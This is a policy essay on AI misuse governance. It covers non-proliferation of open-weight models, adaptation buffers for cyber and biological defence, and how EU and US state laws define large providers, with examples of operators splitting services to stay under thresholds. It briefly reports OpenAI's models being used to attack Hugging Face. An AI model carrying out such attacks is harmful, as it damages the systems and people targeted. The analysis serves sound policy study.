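*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for non-proliferation of AI that could help terrorists cause mass casualties. States would treat such AI much as they treat the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against dangerous use. Publishing such a model's weights would defeat all three measures, because nobody could take them back.

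This approach regulates tens of developers instead of millions of users, and it acts before the first copy gets out. It works only if someone recognises a dangerous model before its release, and so far developers have mainly made that judgment themselves. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 and trained a copy for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. The company concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available and published it, but nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision. Tests can also miss abilities that users add later with better tools.

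Non-proliferation also requires every country with a capable developer to agree, and there is little sign that they will. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and in August the White House's voluntary system for reviewing closed models reportedly did not cover open ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that an American ban on open models would leave the world relying on Chinese ones, which anyone could still download. Hedlin proposes that the government pay American developers to build safer open models and share the safety methods with China, as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

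Hedlin's proposal relies on developers finding a way to remove dangerous abilities so thoroughly that users cannot restore them. Özcan and her co-authors support research on this but acknowledge criticism that existing methods either weaken useful abilities or are not robust. *Beyond the Binary*, a longer report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), proposes stricter conditions for more capable models instead of a single choice between open and closed. Developers could keep publishing most models, and only the most dangerous would stay private or go to verified users.

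The last assumption is that few organisations can train a dangerous model. That is true at the frontier today, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Holding back publication can therefore delay the spread of an ability by months or years, but probably cannot stop it for good unless governments control much more ordinary computing.

### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, focuses on that falling cost in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She thinks keeping a capability from spreading would be unrealistic and authoritarian, because it means controlling more and more people and computers as the capability gets cheaper. She would instead use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to strengthen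 society's defences.

Her approach works only if the buffer is longer than the time people need to prepare. Suppose a security upgrade takes 18 months to reach most hospitals. With a six-month lag, hospitals that have not upgraded are exposed for up to a year. A 12-month lag would cut that to six months. Non-proliferation and adaptation help each other, because delaying publication gives defenders more time, and the delay helps little if they don't use it.

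The best evidence for adaptation comes from software. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws. By November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's later report of more AI-assisted attacks is consistent with this, because those attackers mostly used weaknesses that organisations had left open for years.

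Open-weight models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because, he says, hospitals can't adapt within a week as ransomware gangs can.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also expects attackers to gain more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. The organisations that most need to adapt are often the slowest to do so, and a patch does not protect a company that never installs it.

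Useful defences exist for biology, but they take longer to build. Özcan and her co-authors recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would regulate a small number of suppliers, much as precursor controls do. Screening would work against someone who has an AI model but no materials, whatever computer the model runs on. Vaccines and better outbreak monitoring would limit the damage if screening failed, but countries may need years to prepare them. The case for keeping a model unpublished is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking, where companies can fix many weaknesses within the lag.

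Neither approach does much about abuse images that people make and keep private. The models are already public, and no equivalent of a software patch can protect a child from someone who has her photo. Hosts and platforms can find and remove images that people share, and police can investigate offenders, but neither can reach an image that never leaves a private computer.

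## How should the law decide what counts as large scale?

A law that regulates large providers and leaves private users alone has to define "large". Lawmakers have used the number of users, revenue, the computing power used to train a model, and whether the supplier acts commercially. Users and revenue are the best measures of reach, provided the law counts businesses with the same owner together. Any such threshold works better for deciding who must pay for audits than who may sell a harmful product, because a seller can split a business into pieces that each fall below the threshold.

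California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, includes a sensible test for choosing a measure. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer, according to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

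| Measure | Example | What it captures | What it misses | Cheapest way to stay under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 45 million a month in the EU's Digital Services Act | Services that reach much of the public, free or paid | Harmful services with a few million users, and copies people run at home | Split the service, or count users narrowly |
| Revenue | $500 million a year in California, New York and Illinois | Firms that can afford to comply | Popular free tools, and rich start-ups with few sales | Split the company, if the law ignores affiliates |
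| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations in the three states, 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act | Developers of the largest models, before release | Small but capable models, and firms that only deploy | Train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, or license a model |
| Commercial purpose | The AI Act's rules on supplying the market | Every business, from its first customer | Volunteers, however popular their tool | Give the tool away with no visible business behind it |

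### Users

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Smaller ones still have the law's ordinary duties.

Companies count their own users, which makes the totals hard to check. Telegram declared 41 million users in early 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). The technology site Mezha (2024) reported that Telegram gave no updated figure when one was due that August, and that the European Commission's research centre was trying to work out the true number. The messaging company Discord (2026) says only that its number is "well below 45 million".

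On 31 August 2026 the European Commission put ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in the Digital Services Act's strictest class, based on user numbers they had declared themselves (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Roblox had 46.6 million users, just over the threshold, the news site Creatives Unite reported. ChatGPT had enough users to be designated much sooner. OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million users of ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025, but lawyers disagreed about whether a chatbot is a search engine, as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains. The extra duties start in January 2027, about 15 months after the disclosure and more than twice the usual diffusion lag.

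The Commission counts users of a particular service or feature, so a company's total can be much larger. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are only part of its EU user base. The legal status of its ordinary chat function is unsettled, though Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks as a "related system".

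A threshold this high also misses most sellers of harmful tools. Even if every EU visit to the ten biggest nudification sites in October 2026 came from a different person, the ten together would have had only a seventh of the users needed to reach the threshold.

### Revenue and training compute

California, New York and Illinois use two measures, training computation and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will also require them to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as describing each new model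 and reporting serious incidents.

These thresholds are partly the result of bargaining. Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute, and it also covered models distilled from frontier models at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. In March 2026 New York adopted California's revenue test instead. The New York Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no clause on distillation, so a developer with revenue below the threshold can cheaply copy much of a frontier model's ability without being covered by the law.

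Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, but it has little to do with danger. *More on SB 53*, from Out of Control, a newsletter critical of the law, argues that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is no safer when a small start-up trains it. The legislature accepts in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may need another law later. The newsletter also warns that thresholds can discourage firms from growing past them, as France's rules for companies with 50 employees have. About 9,100 American companies have sales above $500 million, but a bank or retailer can avoid being classed as large by licensing and customising someone else's model.

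Training compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it predicts a model's abilities less well than it used to. Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose proposal for regulating companies comes below, give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini. It was probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but it matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release. Reasoning models like these also do better when they have more time to work on a question, which training compute doesn't measure.

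A fixed computation threshold also works less well over time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.8 each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a developer can match a 10²⁶-operation model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 4.6 × 10²⁴ after three. The latter is below even the EU's threshold, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The number of models above 10²⁶ should also grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to projections in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while missing equally capable models trained with less computation.

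None of this measures deployment. A company could train an enormous model and never deploy it, and an app with ten million users could run on a tiny one. Didech's Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, comes closer because it puts duties on "large chatbot providers" as well as frontier developers.

### Commercial purpose

A regulator can usually recognise a commercial purpose from a price or an advertisement, but a test based on commercial purpose covers even a seller with three customers. It therefore works well for banning a product but poorly for imposing an expensive audit. Exemptions are simplest when they name a type of institution. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, so a university that sold a chatbot would lose the exemption for that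 business. Free tools are harder to classify, because a regulator has to decide when a tool funded by anonymous donations becomes a business.

### Regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the Carnegie Endowment proposal, would select companies by size and regulate how each one operates as a whole. Its sample rule covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

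Supporters of a rule based on company spending argue that legislators would need to revise it less often, because they can follow a few companies' spending more easily than changes in training methods. Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. An insider might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal an algorithm. A capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons could become dangerous when it works with a weaker model that knows about them.

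A rule on companies also avoids arguments about when a modified model counts as new, because the company would report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Product rules suit medicines better because a pill does not change in this way after it leaves the factory.

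A company might divide its research spending among subsidiaries to avoid counting as large scale, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. This answer is convincing for the five to ten American firms at the frontier, since it would be obvious if one of them suddenly split into several.

The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They say strict rules on use and possession might then be necessary but would threaten personal liberty, and they recommend spending heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Their rule helps least once a capability has spread. For example, a threshold for research spending would never apply to a nudification operator, who does no research.

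### A small firm on a large firm's model

A company with 12 employees might download an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, fine-tune it with 10²² more, and sell it as a companion app to 400,000 people, with revenue of $3 million. The company would be far below the thresholds for users and revenue, and whether the compute rule covers it is disputed.

SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Out of Control's newsletter concludes that the small firm has no duties because it did not carry out the original run. A reader replied that the wording seems to add that run to the firm's total. The newsletter's reading fits the law better, since the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power. On the reader's view,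 a student who fine-tuned the model for an evening would become a frontier developer.

The original developer's duties are unclear too. It must publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of its model, but SB 53 does not specify whose modifications count, and the developer of an open-weight model may never hear of changes other people make. An amendment to the Illinois bill would relieve the original developer of responsibility for versions made by unaffiliated people. Whoever modified the model would be responsible, but only if they met the definition of a frontier developer, which the 12-person firm would not.

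Model licences do little to fill this gap. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% had permissive licences that leave little room for limits on use.

The firm selling the app should therefore be responsible for what the app does, even if the firm is small. It knows that it is selling a companion to teenagers, and the model's developer may not know this. To keep costs down, the law could let the firm rely on the developer's published tests for anything it has not changed, and require new tests only for its own modifications.

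### One operator with thirty storefronts

Suppose a law requires every image-generation service with more than a million monthly users to check customers' ages and pay for a yearly audit, at a total cost of $400,000. An operator with 2.4 million users splits them among thirty websites with different names, 80,000 users on each, and runs all the sites from the same servers.

If each site costs $600 a year for a domain name and hosting, thirty sites cost $18,000 a year. If 2% of users pay $10 a month, the operator earns about $5.8 million a year, so he avoids a $400,000 bill by spending 0.3% of his revenue. Thirty sites is a modest number for this trade, since the network of disguised nudification apps used more than 400 apps and domains. Drug makers similarly split up their purchases of cold tablets.

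A rule on common ownership would count all 2.4 million users together. The three state laws already combine the revenue of affiliates, meaning people or companies under common control, directly or through intermediaries. New York and Illinois also treat a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, and New York requires large developers to list all their business names and, if privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. These rules would work if the operator used his own company. If he paid thirty people to lend their names, investigators would have to prove the connection from shared servers, identical code or the same support staff.

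Grouping firms by ownership would impose some costs on honest ones. If 5,000 small firms each spent three hours a year on an ownership form, at $60 an hour, the total would be $900,000. Grouping firms wrongly would cost much more. Suppose an investor owns 30% of eight unrelated start-ups with 150,000 users each. If the law treated a 25% stake as control, each start-up would belong to a group with 1.2 million users and face a $400,000 bill that it might not be able to pay. A 50% threshold would spare them, but a dishonest operator could then keep 49% and let friends hold the rest.

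The regulator could instead ask payment processors to add up the sales of shops that pay into the same bank account. Processors see only paying customers, 48,000 in this case, so the law would need a threshold based on revenue, such as $5 million a year. The operator could then open thirty accounts in thirty names. At $2,000 a year for each name, his costs would rise from $18,000 to $78,000, still much less than the cost of complying. A processor could close any of these accounts. He could also accept cryptocurrency.

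Shared accounts are common among lawful businesses too. An online marketplace collects money for thousands of sellers, and a web agency may do so for twenty shops. If processors checked 200,000 small shops and wrongly flagged 1% of them, 2,000 honest firms would have to explain themselves. If each sold $10,000 a month, freezing their accounts for two weeks would delay about $9 million in payments. Requiring processors to ask questions before freezing an account would avoid most of these delays.

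Both rules make splitting harder without making it unprofitable. Splitting would stop being useful if the law had no threshold for the conduct lawmakers most want to prevent. The EU's ban on nudification services has no minimum number of users, so thirty small sites are as illegal as one large site. Lawmakers can then keep thresholds for audits and paperwork, where a firm that evades them does less damage.

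### Do these rules protect the largest companies?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that only large companies can afford to comply. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a 2025 coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, made this objection to the audits and testing in an early draft of the RAISE Act. A compliance programme costing $5 million a year would take 25% of a company's revenue if it earned $20 million, 1% if it earned $500 million and 0.01% if it earned $50 billion.

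The usual reply is to exempt small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold relieves start-ups and reduces pressure towards concentration. The $20 million company then pays almost nothing, but a firm that has just passed $500 million still bears a hundred times the relative burden of its largest rival. Adding duties in steps as revenue grows would reduce this disparity but make the law more complicated.

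Legislators have since made the state laws less strict. California dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 when it raised the revenue threshold. New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and, on the day the state's House passed it, published a safety framework designed to match the three states' requirements, Crowell & Moring report. The laws exempt smaller competitors, so they seem unlikely to keep them out of the market, though a sceptic could take OpenAI's support as a sign that the rules suit the largest companies. OpenAI may simply prefer three similar laws to fifty different ones. It will take time to learn whether the laws deter new companies, because SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, New York's law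 starts in January 2027 and Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Laws this new can hardly explain why closed providers already dominate the market.

The risk that a few companies will control access is more serious. Large providers, like other gatekeepers, will refuse some lawful customers. A government that wants to cut people off also needs to pressure only a few firms, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed.

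Outside supervision addresses part of this worry. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that ChatGPT's new status under the DSA subjects it to independent audits and gives approved researchers a right to request data. They think OpenAI could also come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for dominant platforms, if it meets that law's criteria. But an audit does not help a customer whom a provider has refused. He can still run an open-weight model himself or rent one from another host, as long as the law does not also make every host refuse him.
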